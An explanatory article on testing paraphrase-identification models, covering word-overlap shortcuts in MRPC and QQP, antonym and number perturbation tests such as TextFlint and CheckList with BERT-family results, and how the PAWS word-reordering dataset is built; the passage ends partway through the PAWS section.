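# Testing paraphrase models with antonym, number, word-order and style changes

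## Paraphrase identification and the word-overlap shortcut

Paraphrase identification is the natural language processing task of deciding whether two sentences have the same meaning. Question-and-answer websites use it to merge duplicate questions, and plagiarism software uses it to find copied passages that have been reworded. A sentence-pair model takes two sentences and returns a label or score for the relation between them. Such models can score about 90% on ordinary test data, partly by relying on word overlap, since sentences with the same meaning tend to share many words. Researchers therefore build test pairs in which word overlap is a poor guide to meaning, by swapping in an antonym, changing a number, reordering the words or altering the style.

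### What counts as the same meaning

The strict definition of paraphrase rests on entailment. One sentence entails another when a person who believes the first would conclude that the second is very probably true as well. Androutsopoulos and Malakasiotis (2009), in *A Survey of Paraphrasing and Textual Entailment Methods*, treat paraphrase as entailment in both directions and put the idea in logical form. Let φ₁ and φ₂ stand for the logical meanings of the two sentences, and B for the background knowledge that all speakers share. The sentences are paraphrases if and only if

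(φ₁ ∧ B) ⊨ φ₂ and (φ₂ ∧ B) ⊨ φ₁,

where ∧ means "and" and ⊨ means "entails". Take "Leonardo da Vinci painted the Mona Lisa" and "Mona Lisa is the work of Leonardo da Vinci". The first entails the second, given that whatever a person paints is that person's work. The reverse does not follow, since a work may also be a symphony. But if B includes the fact that the Mona Lisa is a painting, the reverse does follow and the two sentences become paraphrases. So even the strict definition leaves something open, because nobody has a settled list of what belongs in B.

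Questions need an extra step because they are neither true nor false. Androutsopoulos and Malakasiotis use the same placeholder for the unknown person or thing in both questions, then check entailment as before. In practice, one question entails another when an answer to the first also answers the second.

Nighojkar and Licato (2021), in *Improving Paraphrase Detection with the Adversarial Paraphrasing Task*, adopt the two-way standard. Most other work is looser. Androutsopoulos and Malakasiotis themselves allow that paraphrases may convey only "almost" the same information. For example, most people would accept "Wonderworks Ltd. constructed the new bridge" and "Wonderworks Ltd. is the constructor of the new bridge" as paraphrases, although the second leaves open whether the bridge is finished. Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2022), in *Paraphrase Identification with Deep Learning*, start from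 "quasi-paraphrases", which need only be approximately equivalent. Their list of paraphrase types includes replacing "bought its competitors" with "intends to buy its competitors", a change that clearly fails the two-way standard.

### Two datasets, two standards

The Microsoft Research Paraphrase Corpus (MRPC) contains 5,801 sentence pairs from online news. Dolan and Brockett (2005), in *Automatically Constructing a Corpus of Sentential Paraphrases*, started from clusters of articles on the same topic. They kept pairs that shared at least three words but whose vocabularies differed by at least eight insertions or deletions. They then used a classifier to find likely paraphrases among these and drew the final pairs at random from its output. Two people judged each pair, and a third settled disagreements. The judges accepted 67% of the pairs as equivalent. In one accepted pair, the first sentence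 is "Charles O. Prince, 53, was named as Mr. Weill's successor", and the second reports the same appointment but adds that Prince had long been a confidant of Weill.

Here the second sentence entails the first, but the first does not entail the second. Dolan and Brockett describe most of their positive pairs as "mostly bidirectional entailments". They say they accepted this compromise because requiring full two-way entailment would have left them with pairs of almost identical strings. The two judges agreed on 84% of pairs. Agreement fell when the researchers tried to make the task more concrete by adding a checkbox for cases where one sentence fully entailed the other.

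Some MRPC pairs may be labeled "equivalent" even though their figures differ, which matters for any test that changes numbers. Before showing the sentences to the judges, Dolan and Brockett replaced several classes of expression, including sums of money and days of the week, with generic tags, and they restored the original text only in the released version. A judge who saw the same money tag in both sentences could not tell whether the amounts matched.

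Quora Question Pairs (QQP) is much larger, at about 400,000 pairs of questions from the website Quora, each marked as duplicate or not. The company wanted a single page for each distinct question. Its announcement, which Baselight's *First Quora Dataset Release* reproduces, gives an example of two questions that should not exist separately:

- "What is the most populous state in the USA?"
- "Which state in the United States has the most people?"

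In the Quora data, two questions are duplicates if they have identical intent. When the data came out, the software company Explosion phrased this as whether they request the same information. Quora's first sampling method returned far more duplicates than non-duplicates, so the company added negative examples, some of them from pairs of "related questions" on similar topics. Quora warned that the resulting dataset does not represent the questions people ask on the site.

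*GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) includes both datasets in its widely used suite of nine language tasks for comparing models. In its data, 68% of MRPC pairs are paraphrases and 63% of QQP pairs are not, so a program that answers "same" to everything gets about two thirds of MRPC right. Because of this imbalance, *GLUE* reports both accuracy and F1, which balances false alarms against missed paraphrases.

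The choice of standard can change a model's score considerably. For *PARAPHRASUS*, a benchmark that combines ten datasets, Michail, Clematide and Opitz (2024) gave MRPC pairs to Meta's language model Llama 3 and varied only the wording of the question. The model was wrong on 23.6% of pairs when asked whether the sentences were "paraphrases", and on 45.9% when asked whether they were "semantically equivalent". Across the benchmark, the second wording made the model much less likely to answer yes. On a dataset with loose positive labels, this raises the error rate, even though a strict reader might agree with some of the answers marked wrong.

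### Reading the sentences together or apart

Sentence-pair models come in two main designs. A cross-encoder takes both sentences as one input, with a separator between them. BERT, the language model Google introduced in 2018, works this way after fine-tuning (further training on labelled examples of one task). Its attention layers can relate any word in one sentence to any word in the other, and a final layer turns the result into a label. Prompting a large language model with both sentences for a yes-or-no answer, as in the Llama 3 experiment, is a newer form of the same design.

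The other design encodes each sentence separately. The model turns each one into a text embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, and a simple formula then compares the two lists. The usual formula is the cosine. For vectors u and v,

cosine(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|),

where u · v is the sum of the products of matching entries and |u| is the length of the vector, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

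Speed is the main reason to encode sentences separately. *Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019) considers the search for the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences. A cross-encoder has to process all 49,995,000 possible pairs, which took about 65 hours on the hardware of the time. The Sentence-BERT model computes 10,000 embeddings and compares them by cosine similarity, which took about 5 seconds. Encoding sentences separately can reduce accuracy, because the model must compress each sentence without access to the other. On a test of whether two arguments make similar points, with a topic absent from the training data, Sentence-BERT's correlation with human ratings was about 7 points lower than BERT's. Reimers and Gurevych attribute the difference to BERT's ability to compare the sentences directly, word by word.

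An embedding model returns a score, so someone has to choose the cut-off above which a pair counts as a paraphrase. *Do LLMs Understand Context?* (2026), which still includes MRPC among its ten datasets, tries a range of cut-offs and reports the best F1. This measure is generous because a user with unlabelled pairs has no correct answers to use in choosing the cut-off.

Paraphrases usually get high similarity scores and contradictions low ones, as *Explainable Semantic Text Relations* (2025) notes, but two sentences can also score highly without being equivalent. Michail and colleagues took 338 sentence pairs that people had rated between 4 and 5 out of 5 for similarity and had two annotators judge whether each pair was a paraphrase. Only 109 of the pairs (32%) were judged to be paraphrases.

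### Measuring word overlap

The cosine also works on much simpler vectors than embeddings. *PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019), which introduced a dataset of reordered sentence pairs, measures word overlap as the cosine of two word-count vectors. Each entry in a vector is the number of times a particular word occurs in the sentence. This representation is called a bag of words because it does not record word order.

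Their opening example compares "flights from New York to Florida" with "flights from Florida to New York". Both phrases contain the same six words once each (flights, from, New, York, to and Florida), so both vectors are (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1). The sum of products is 6 and each vector has length √6, so the overlap is 6 / (√6 × √6) = 1.0. This is the highest possible value, even though the phrases describe opposite journeys.

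"Flights to Florida from NYC" means the same as the first phrase. The two share four words, out of six in the first and five in the second, so their overlap is 4 / √(6 × 5), or about 0.73. Word overlap therefore ranks a phrase with a different meaning above one with the same meaning. The duplicate questions about the most populous state score even lower, at about 0.61, and part of that score comes from the word "the", which occurs twice in each question.

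Other studies measure overlap differently. The Jaccard index divides the number of distinct words the two sentences share by the number of distinct words in the two combined. *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training* (Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar, 2022) divides the number of shared words by the number of distinct words in the shorter text. These measures give 0.57 and 0.80 for the NYC phrase, so overlap figures from different papers are not directly comparable. All three measures give 1.0 for the reversed flights.

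### Why QQP rewards the shortcut

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the task is meant to test. Word overlap is a shortcut in QQP. Yaghoobzadeh, Mehri and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples*, found an average word overlap (Jaccard index) of 0.51 for duplicate pairs and 0.34 for the rest. They also trained a deliberately weak model that represents each question as the average of its word vectors, which discards word order. It reached 81.1% accuracy on ordinary QQP pairs, against 91.3% for BERT. Some of the weak model's accuracy surely comes from information about which words have related meanings, but none of it can come from word order, such as the difference between "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York".

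The correlation is strongest among pairs whose questions contain exactly the same words. Zhang and colleagues counted roughly 1,000 such pairs in QQP, and 80% of them are paraphrases, compared with 37% of pairs in the whole dataset. People asking the same question often use the same words, whereas the negative examples come mainly from related questions, which seldom share all their words. A model that treats identical words as a sign of the same meaning is therefore using a real pattern in QQP.

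Training also does little to correct the word-overlap rule. It adjusts the model to reduce its overall errors, and only about 200 of the 400,000 pairs are exceptions to the rule. A model that gets all of them wrong loses 0.05 percentage points of accuracy, too little to notice in an ordinary test score.

QQP has at least one other shortcut. *Selection Bias Explorations and Debias Methods for Natural Language Sentence Matching Datasets* (2019) describes how the label can be predicted partly from how often a question appears in the dataset and how many other questions both members of a pair appear with. These counts reflect how Quora sampled the pairs and are unrelated to what the questions mean. In MRPC, paired sentences share many words whatever the label, and the three-word minimum excluded every paraphrase with entirely new wording. *Pointwise Paraphrase Appraisal is Potentially Problematic*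 (2020) points to this overlap as a source of skewed model decisions.

### Edits that change the answer and edits that preserve it

Researchers test whether a model relies on word overlap by making controlled edits, called perturbations, to sentences. A label-changing perturbation changes the correct answer for the pair, and a label-preserving one does not. The table pairs the sentence "The morning flight from New York to Florida left three hours late" with five edited versions. The last column gives each version's word overlap with the original, measured by cosine similarity.

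| Edit | Edited sentence | Same meaning? | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym swap | The morning flight from New York to Florida left three hours early. | No | 0.92 |
| Changed number | The morning flight from New York to Florida left five hours late. | No | 0.92 |
| Respelled number | The morning flight from New York to Florida left 3 hours late. | Yes | 0.92 |
| Reordering | The morning flight from Florida to New York left three hours late. | No | 1.00 |
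| Informal rewriting | yeah the morning flight from NYC to Florida left three hrs late | Yes | 0.75 |

No word-overlap cut-off classifies all five examples correctly. Replacing "three" with "five" changes the meaning and replacing it with "3" does not, but both change one word in twelve and so give the same overlap. The informal version keeps the meaning despite having the lowest overlap in the table.

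The kind of edit does not by itself determine whether a pair is a paraphrase, either, so whoever builds the test has to check each edited pair. "The morning flight to Florida from New York left three hours late" is also a reordering with an overlap of 1.00, but it keeps the original meaning. Bandel and colleagues give a similar case from QQP-based data, in which a question about whether to prefer "study or job" becomes one about "job or study". An antonym can also preserve the meaning if a negation is added, as in Zhou and colleagues' example of a program that "runs fast" and one that "does not run slowly".

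According to Zhang and colleagues, most earlier attempts to break language systems used edits that leave the correct label unchanged. They name one notable exception, a study that used synonym and antonym swaps to test natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral to another. Relying on one kind of edit matters because a model that answers "same" to every pair passes any test made only of meaning-preserving rewrites, and a model that always answers "different" gets a perfect score on antonym swaps and changed numbers.

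## Swapping antonyms and changing numbers

Researchers first built antonym-swap and number-change tests for natural language inference (NLI), where the first sentence of a pair is called the premise and the second the hypothesis. The tests for paraphrase models reuse their procedures and part of their code.

### One-word swaps in natural language inference

Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg (2018), in *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences*, tested whether NLI models can make inferences that depend on how individual words relate to each other. They took premises from the training data of SNLI, a dataset of 570,000 NLI pairs based on image captions, and generated each hypothesis by replacing one word of the premise. A synonym gives entailment, while an antonym gives a contradiction, as does another member of the same category, such as when "The man is holding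 a saxophone" becomes "The man is holding an electric guitar". Every replacement word occurred in SNLI's training data, so unfamiliar vocabulary could not explain a model's errors.

The replacement words came from websites for learners of English and from WordNet, a lexical database that groups words into senses and records relations such as antonymy. A filter removed sentences in which the new word formed an unusual combination with its neighbour, such as "Michael Syria" in place of "Michael Jordan". Three crowd workers then checked each pair. The resulting 8,193 pairs were easy for people. Glockner and colleagues estimate human accuracy at 94.1%, compared with 87.7% on SNLI's own test data.

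Three models that had no access to WordNet scored between 84.7% and 87.9% on ordinary SNLI pairs and between 51.9% and 65.6% on the new pairs. Their accuracy ranged from 41.6% to 70.4% on the main antonym category, from 53.1% to 75.5% on cardinal numbers ("five" and "seven"), and from 2.1% to 21.0% on ordinal numbers ("fifth" and "16th"). They labeled 86.1% to 99.7% of the synonym pairs correctly. Glockner and colleagues attributed this to word overlap, since a model that predicts "entailment" whenever two sentences share nearly all their words will get synonyms right and antonyms wrong.

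The scores can be misleading because 87% of the pairs are contradictions. A program that always answered "contradiction" would beat every system in the study, including a WordNet lookup that scored 85.8%. For this reason, Glockner and colleagues warn against using the set for training or as the main test of an NLI model.

In *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) automated the antonym test. They processed each sentence in the development data of MNLI, a multi-genre NLI dataset, separately. Their program used the Lesk algorithm to estimate the sense of each noun and adjective by comparing dictionary definitions with the rest of the sentence, then substituted an antonym sampled from WordNet. The original and edited sentences formed a new pair labelled "contradiction", such as "I love the Cinderella story" and "I hate the Cinderella story".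 At least two of three annotators accepted that label for 86 of 100 sampled pairs.

Six models that scored between 63.5% and 74.8% on ordinary MNLI pairs got between 3.6% and 36.4% of these antonym pairs right. About 87% of the errors were false "entailment" answers. The lowest scores, 6.3% and 3.6% on the two halves of the test, came from a model that represents a sentence as a bag of word vectors, so two sentences that differ by one word have almost the same representation. The simple baseline models did much better on MNLI's own examples of antonymy, averaging 67%, because other words in ordinary pairs often reveal the answer.

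For numbers, Naik and colleagues applied three rules to sentences from algebra problems. For example, a premise might be that Tim has 350 pounds of cement.

- For entailment, the program changes the number and puts "less than" or "more than" in front of it, so that the hypothesis gives Tim less than 750 pounds.
- For contradiction, it either changes the number or puts "less than" or "more than" in front of the unchanged number.
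- For neutral, it reverses the entailment pair. From "less than 750 pounds" nobody can conclude that Tim has 350.

This produced 7,596 pairs. Since the rules generate all three labels for each premise, always giving the same answer would be right about a third of the time. All six models did worse, with accuracies between 21.2% and 31.3%. Naik and colleagues found that 78% of the errors shared by the best and worst models were again false "entailment" answers. In many of the other shared errors, the models labelled a true entailment a contradiction when it contained "more than" or "less than". The crowd workers who wrote MNLI often used those phrases to make up contradictions, so the models had learned to associate the phrases with that label.

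### From contradictions to non-paraphrases

A contradiction is easy to reuse as a paraphrase test, because two sentences that contradict each other cannot have the same meaning. The number test is less useful for paraphrase than for NLI, because all three of Naik and colleagues' rules produce non-paraphrases. Paraphrase in the strict sense requires entailment in both directions. That Tim has 350 pounds of cement entails that he has less than 750, but the reverse does not hold, so even this pair is not a paraphrase. A model that always answered "not a paraphrase" would therefore get every pair right, whereas the mixture of labels in NLI made a constant answer useless.

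Gui, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *TextFlint*, released a toolkit that applies edits like these to existing datasets for twelve language tasks. For paraphrase data it has an antonym generator called SwapWord and a number generator called SwapNum. The documentation of TextFlint describes SwapWord as an implementation of Naik and colleagues' test, and the source code of TextFlint shows what it does to a pair:

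1. It rejects the pair unless the label is "paraphrase".
2. It goes through the words of the second sentence in order, skipping those on a blacklist.
3. For each word, the Lesk algorithm chooses the WordNet sense whose definition has the most words in common with the sentence.
4. It continues only if that sense is a noun or a "satellite" adjective, WordNet's term for an adjective filed under a more basic one, as "sweltering" is under "hot".
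5. It looks up the antonyms of every word that WordNet lists under the sense, and passes over antonyms of more than one word.
6. It checks that the word to be replaced also occurs in the first sentence.
7. It replaces the word in the second sentence, pairs the edited version with the original second sentence, and sets the label to "not a paraphrase".

An invented example starts with the duplicate questions "How do I know whether a boy likes me?" and "How can I tell if this boy loves me?" One WordNet sense of "boy" lists two expressions, "male child" and "boy". The program skips the antonym of "male child", "female child", because it has two words. The antonym of "boy" is "girl", so the program outputs "How can I tell if this girl loves me?" paired with "How can I tell if this boy loves me?"

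For the antonym swap on QQP, the generator pairs a question with an edited copy of itself instead of a question written by someone else, so the first question about boys no longer appears in the test. The two questions in the example have a Jaccard overlap of 0.80, whereas Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues found an average of 0.51 for real duplicates in QQP. The test therefore differs from ordinary QQP data in its nearly identical wording as well as in the added antonym.

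Because the generator uses only nouns and satellite adjectives, its antonym pairs are mostly nouns, such as "boy" and "girl". WordNet attaches most adjective antonyms to basic adjectives such as "good" and "bad", which have a different tag and are excluded, as are verbs. The documentation illustrates the generator with "I hate this book" and "This book is my favorite", but the code could not produce this pair because its two outputs always have the same sentence frame.

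Looking up antonyms for every word listed under a sense can also produce odd replacements. In the copy of Naik and colleagues' test on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing datasets, "You can get an all-inclusive package" became "You can get an all-inclusive hardware". WordNet lists "package" as another word for software, and the antonym of "software" is "hardware". TextFlint's code specifically bans "civilian" as a replacement, probably because one WordNet sense of "man" is "serviceman". Wrong senses like these are one source of doubtful labels.

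### Changing a number and respelling it

TextFlint's source code shows that SwapNum searches the second sentence for the first word made up entirely of digits. It ignores values from 1000 to 2020, presumably because they may be years. A helper function then writes a contradictory version of the sentence. SwapNum pairs the original second sentence with this version and labels the pair "not a paraphrase". It never checks whether the original pair was a paraphrase, and doesn't need to, because it discards the first sentence here too.

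The search misses many numbers. It finds the "3" in "3 sisters" but not the "two" in "two hands", which is the documentation's own example. It also misses the "1500" in "1500 calories".

Both paraphrase sets therefore contain only non-paraphrases, which is why a constant answer of "different" passes them.

The generators' names can cause a second misunderstanding. "Swapping a number word" could mean changing a number's value, from 12 to 42, or respelling it, from "1" to "one", and the two edits have opposite correct answers. Despite its name, "NumWord", the number generator for NLI data, changes the value. In TextFlint's code, it runs the same search as SwapNum, calls the same helper function and labels the result "contradiction". Gui and colleagues describe SwapNum as changing numbers into different ones, such as Tom's 3 sisters becoming 2 sisters. The helper may sometimes add a phrase as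 well, since the documentation's example for NumWord pairs "10 students" with "more than 20 students".

Two related tools also change a number's value. SwapNum, a TextFlint tool for any kind of text, replaces a number with a random whole number from 0 to one more than the original, so 3 becomes 0, 1, 2 or 4. *Word Swap by Changing Number*, in the TextAttack toolkit, returns sentences with altered numbers, and its code imports converters between digits and words to help make those changes.

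A test that included both operations would be much harder to pass by accident. Consider three rules that a model might follow when two sentences differ only in a number:

| Rule | Changed value: "3" to "5" (correct answer: different) | Respelling: "3" to "three" (correct answer: same) |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore numbers | 0% | 100% |
| Treat any difference in the written number as a difference in meaning | 100% | 0% |
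| Compare the values | 100% | 100% |

Testing whether a model compares quantities requires both changing the values of numbers and respelling them, such as writing "3" as "three". A model that only notices differing characters could pass a test with changed values alone, and one that ignores numbers could pass a test with respellings alone. Failing to detect a model that ignores numbers would matter in practice for a website that merges duplicate questions, because the model would merge a question about 3 children with one about 5.

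It helps to make both edits to the same sentences and count a sentence as correct only if the model handles both. Let *a* be the model's accuracy on changed values and *r* its accuracy on respellings, both as fractions. The share of sentences on which it gets both right, *b*, must satisfy

max(0, *a* + *r* − 1) ≤ *b* ≤ min(*a*, *r*).

A model that scores 57% on changed values and 90% on respellings gets both right for 47% to 57% of sentences. If it scored only 43% on respellings, it might not get both right for any sentence.

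### BERT on edited Quora pairs

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2022), in *DABERT*, used TextFlint to test BERT and several of its variants as baselines for their own modified BERT. They call the two edits SwapAnt and NumWord on all datasets, which are TextFlint's names for its NLI generators. In their Quora examples, the two questions differ in one word or number, as they do in the output of TextFlint's paraphrase generators.

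| Model | Ordinary QQP | After antonym swap | After number change |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 89.0% | 48.58% | 56.96% |
| SyntaxBERT | 89.6% | 49.30% | 56.37% |
| SemBERT | 90.2% | 50.92% | 53.15% |
| UERBERT | 90.5% | 48.57% | 54.86% |

BERT's accuracy gap is 40 points for antonyms and 32 for numbers. The variants SyntaxBERT, SemBERT and UERBERT add grammatical structure, information about meaning in context and knowledge of synonyms, respectively, but these additions make almost no difference here. Of the four models, UERBERT has the highest ordinary score and, by a very small margin, the lowest score on antonyms. This is not very surprising, because a list of synonyms helps a model decide that two different words mean the same thing but contains nothing about which words exclude each other.

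Since every correct answer is "different", a score of 48.58% means that BERT called about 51% of the pairs duplicates. A program that relied only on word overlap would call nearly all of them duplicates and score close to zero, much as the bag of word vectors did in Naik and colleagues' test. BERT is clearly doing more than that, because it often rejects a pair over a single changed word, so a score near 50% doesn't mean it is guessing. However, a program that ignored the questions and answered "different" 63% of the time, the share of non-duplicates in QQP, would score 63% and beat BERT on both edits.

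The paper includes two of the pairs that BERT wrongly classified as duplicates. In one, the first question is how to tell "if this girl loves me", and the second is the same question about "this boy". In the other, the first question is how many numbers with 12 digits have the sum of 4, and the second is how many with 42 digits do.

QQP's training data is a plausible cause of such errors. The questions in its negative examples tend to differ in several words, so a fine-tuned model can usually rely on another difference and reach high accuracy on these examples without learning that "girl" and "boy" exclude each other.

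### Why opposites look alike to a model

Antonyms are opposite in one respect but similar in nearly every other. "Late" and "early", for example, both describe times. Language models learn about words largely from the contexts in which they occur. BERT's pretraining hides some words in a text and trains the model to predict them from the rest. Either "late" or "early" fits in "The flight left three hours ___", so this training pushes the model's representations of the two words closer together.

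In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) used RoBERTa, a successor to BERT with the same basic design, to fill the gap in "I really ___ the flight". Its suggestions included "enjoyed", "liked", "loved" and "regret". These are all reasonable predictions for a missing word, but a model that judges whether two reviews agree should treat "loved" and "regret" as very different.

Glockner and colleagues measured the effect with GloVe word vectors, which also come from patterns of words occurring together. One of their three models keeps these vectors fixed during training. Its accuracy on contradictions fell steadily as the cosine similarity between the two swapped words rose, from 46.2% for similarities between 0.5 and 0.6 to 20.2% for those above 0.9. The model did especially badly on countries, nationalities and ordinal numbers, and Glockner and colleagues suspect this is because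 the vectors are so close together. The same closeness affects the text embeddings that systems now use for search.

Training on labelled sentence pairs can correct this problem, but it seems to do so one word pair at a time. A second model in the study, ESIM, adjusts its word vectors during training. When no contradiction in the training data contained a given pair of words, ESIM got 40.2% of the test sentence pairs with those words right. With one to four such training examples it got 70.6% right, with five to nine 91.4%, and with a hundred or more 98.5%. So a handful of examples is enough to teach the model that two particular words conflict, but there are a great many such word pairs, and most are rare.

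Naik and colleagues found a similar pattern on MNLI. Of the antonym pairs that both their best and their worst model handled correctly, 89.8% had appeared in a contradiction during training. Of the pairs that both models got wrong, 57.2% had, so seeing a pair in training did not guarantee that a model would handle it correctly.

### SNLI and MNLI

Wang and colleagues report that BERT scored 94.84% on antonym swaps after fine-tuning on the NLI dataset SNLI, higher than its 90.7% on ordinary SNLI pairs. After fine-tuning on MNLI, another NLI dataset, it scored 52.76% and 55.69% on the two halves of the test data, compared with 84.3% and 83.7% on ordinary pairs. The model, task and generator were the same in both cases. BERT's design therefore does not prevent it from recognising antonyms, and a single figure for BERT on antonym swaps would mean very little.

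The way SNLI was built probably explains part of this. Its annotators had to assume that both sentences of a pair describe the same event, so "The president visited Alabama" contradicts "The president visited Mississippi", although a president can visit both. An annotator can therefore write a contradiction by replacing one thing in the caption with another. Such training data should contain many examples in which one conflicting word decides the answer, as it does in the antonym test.

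The SNLI test pairs are also likely to be easier than the MNLI ones. SNLI's image captions often describe people, and the generator swaps mostly nouns, so many of the swaps must be between "man" and "woman" or "boy" and "girl". The word "man" occurs in 248,051 of SNLI's training examples. MNLI covers a much wider range of writing, so the generator has rarer words to replace.

ESIM's scores suggest that results depend heavily on which antonyms are tested. It scored 84.22% on the SNLI antonym swaps that Wang and colleagues used, but on Glockner and colleagues' antonyms, which also appear in SNLI sentences, it scored 70.4% on the main list and 74.6% on those from WordNet. BERT's high SNLI score is good evidence that it learned the opposites common in captions, but weak evidence about opposites in general.

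MNLI can teach models something about conflicting words. When Glockner and colleagues added it to the SNLI training data, accuracy on their test rose for all three models, in one case from 51.9% to 65.8%. Adding SciTail, a smaller set based on science exams, brought no similar improvement. Testing the SNLI-trained model and the MNLI-trained model on both sets of swaps would separate the effect of the training data from the difficulty of the test words.

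The MNLI result is more relevant to QQP because Quora questions cover a wide range of topics, and no shared-event rule encouraged people to write pairs that differ in one conflicting word.

### How numbers reach the model

Like antonyms, numbers are hard to tell apart by context, since almost any sentence containing 12 would still read naturally with 42. The way models split text adds a further complication. BERT processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments from a fixed vocabulary of about 30,000 entries. Common numbers, including 12 and 42, have their own entries, but less common ones are broken into fragments, so 1234 becomes "123" followed by "4".

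This split depends on which strings were frequent in the text used to build the vocabulary, not on the digits' value. In 1234, the token "123" stands for 1,230, whereas on its own it stands for 123. A model has to learn such differences from examples. Respelling a number is also harder than it looks, because "3" and "three" are separate vocabulary entries, linked only by their use in similar sentences.

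Later language models still work with fragments of words, as Shi, Hauer and colleagues (2026) note in a study of how such models register contradictions. Some handle numbers more consistently. Meta's Llama 2, for instance, splits every number into single digits, so a given digit is at least always the same token.

Splitting text into fragments does not explain every error, however. In the questions about 12 and 42 digits, each number is a single token, so BERT receives two different inputs and still labels the questions duplicates. It has not learned to treat that difference as important.

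Results on MNLI suggest that numbers are the more stubborn of the two problems. Gui and colleagues ran eight models on the part of the test data whose genres do not occur in training:

| Model | After antonym swap | After number change |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 55.69% | 49.16% |
| BERT-large | 61.18% | 54.19% |
| RoBERTa-base | 63.53% | 50.32% |
| RoBERTa-large | 74.90% | 54.71% |
| XLNet-base | 70.98% | 48.77% |
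| XLNet-large | 75.69% | 51.35% |
| ALBERT-base | 50.20% | 49.42% |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 69.80% | 46.84% |

In each family, the larger model scored 5 to 20 points higher on antonyms. On numbers, the gains were at most about 5 points, and the largest ALBERT did worse than the smallest. Before the edits, all eight models scored between 82% and 93% on the same pairs. More pretraining seems to make a model better at recognizing which words conflict but, at this scale, to do little for its handling of quantities.

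The antonym scores are all multiples of 1/255, which suggests that the test used only 255 pairs out of nearly 10,000 in the original data. With that many pairs, a score near 55% has a margin of error of about 6 points either way. The difference between ALBERT-base and XLNet-large is far too large to be chance, but BERT-base and BERT-large could plausibly be equal. By the same reasoning, the number test has 775 pairs and a margin of about 3.5 points.

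BERT did worse on antonym swaps than on number changes in Quora. In MNLI it did, if anything, better on antonym swaps, so neither edit is consistently harder.

### Antonyms and comparisons in CheckList

The correct answer is the same throughout TextFlint's paraphrase sets. *Beyond Accuracy* introduces CheckList, a method for testing language models that borrows from software engineering the practice of writing small tests for one function at a time. A user writes a template such as "How can I become more ___?" and fills the gap from a list of words. Each template has a known correct answer, which may be "same" or "different", and the failure rate is the share of cases that a model gets wrong.

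Ribeiro and colleagues tested BERT and RoBERTa after fine-tuning on QQP, where they had accuracies of 91.1% and 91.3%. These are the tests closest to antonym swaps:

| Example pair | Correct answer | BERT failures | RoBERTa failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it unhealthy to eat after 10pm? / Is it unhealthy to eat before 10pm? | Different | 98.0% | 34.4% |
| What was Danielle Bennett's life before becoming an agent? / … after becoming an agent? | Different | 100.0% | 0.0% |
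| How can I become a biased person? / … a person who is not biased? | Different | 18.6% | 0.0% |
| How can I become a positive person? / … a person who is not negative? | Same | 81.6% | 88.6% |
| How can I become more optimistic? / How can I become less pessimistic? | Same | 69.4% | 100.0% |
| How can I become more vocal? / How can I become more outspoken? | Same | 22.8% | 39.2% |

BERT and RoBERTa have almost the same accuracy on QQP but perform very differently on these tests. BERT treats "before" and "after" as interchangeable nearly every time, as a word-overlap rule would. RoBERTa does much better on these opposites and never failed the simple negation test.

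RoBERTa does much worse on pairs where the answer is "same". It fails 88.6% of the time when a negation and an antonym cancel out, and always when "more" and "less" do. Most of this would be explained by a simple rule of answering "different" whenever only one question contains "not" or the two contain opposites. The rule gives perfect scores on negation and would do very well on antonym swaps, but it fails when a pair contains two reversals. If the tests had covered only non-duplicates, as TextFlint's do, RoBERTa would have appeared to understand negation.

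RoBERTa wrongly answered "same" in 78.0% of cases in which one question adds an important modifier, such as "Is Mark Wright a photographer?" and "Is Mark Wright an accredited photographer?". It therefore does not simply answer "different" to everything.

Comparisons without antonyms also caused errors. "Are tigers heavier than insects?" and "What is heavier, insects or tigers?" count as duplicates in CheckList, and RoBERTa got every pair of this type wrong. These errors might be partly defensible, since the answer to the first question is yes or no and the answer to the second is the name of an animal, although both answers give the same fact.

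The paper lists only some of its QQP tests, and none of these changes a number. The closest test replaces a name in one of two questions, for example Donald Trump with John Green, so that the questions are about different people. It edits real Quora questions instead of filling templates. BERT failed 35.1% of the time and RoBERTa 30.1%.

These failure rates are moderate, whereas many of the template tests have rates near 0% or 100%. All the cases from one template share a sentence frame, so one tendency in the model can determine the results for hundreds of them. RoBERTa's results for "before" and "after" varied with the frame. It failed on a third of the questions about eating and on none of those about becoming an agent.

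## Reordering words while keeping them all

An antonym swap or a changed number leaves one word different, and a model can learn to look for it. Reordering removes that clue because every word stays the same. "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?" have a word overlap of 1.0, but they mean different things. The main dataset of such pairs is PAWS, which Zhang and colleagues built from Quora questions and Wikipedia sentences. Its 108,463 pairs include both paraphrases and non-paraphrases, so a model cannot pass by always giving the same answer.

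### How PAWS is made

Most of the non-paraphrases come from a program that swaps words within a sentence:

1. It tags every word with its part of speech. Where a name recognizer is more than 95% confident, it uses the tag "person", "location" or "organization" instead. For "flights from New York to Florida", the tags are noun, preposition, location, preposition, location.
2. It groups the words and phrases that have the same tag, so "New York" and "Florida" form one group.
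3. It refills the sequence of tags from left to right, drawing on the matching group for each slot and using each word or phrase only once. At every slot, a language model trained on a billion words scores the partial sentences, and the program keeps the best 100. This method is called beam search.
4. It takes the best complete sentence other than the original and accepts it if the language model finds it nearly as probable as the original.

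Let s be the original sentence, s′ the new one, and LM the logarithm of the probability that the language model gives a sentence. The program accepts s′ if

LM(s′) ≥ LM(s) − 3.0.

With natural logarithms, this means s′ can be at most e³, or about 20, times less probable than s. "The chef fried the egg" would probably produce no pair, because "The egg fried the chef" is too unlikely. Only about 3% of sentences gave an acceptable swap. Hand-written rules also removed nearly all pairs that only reversed a list, such as "A and B" and "B and A".

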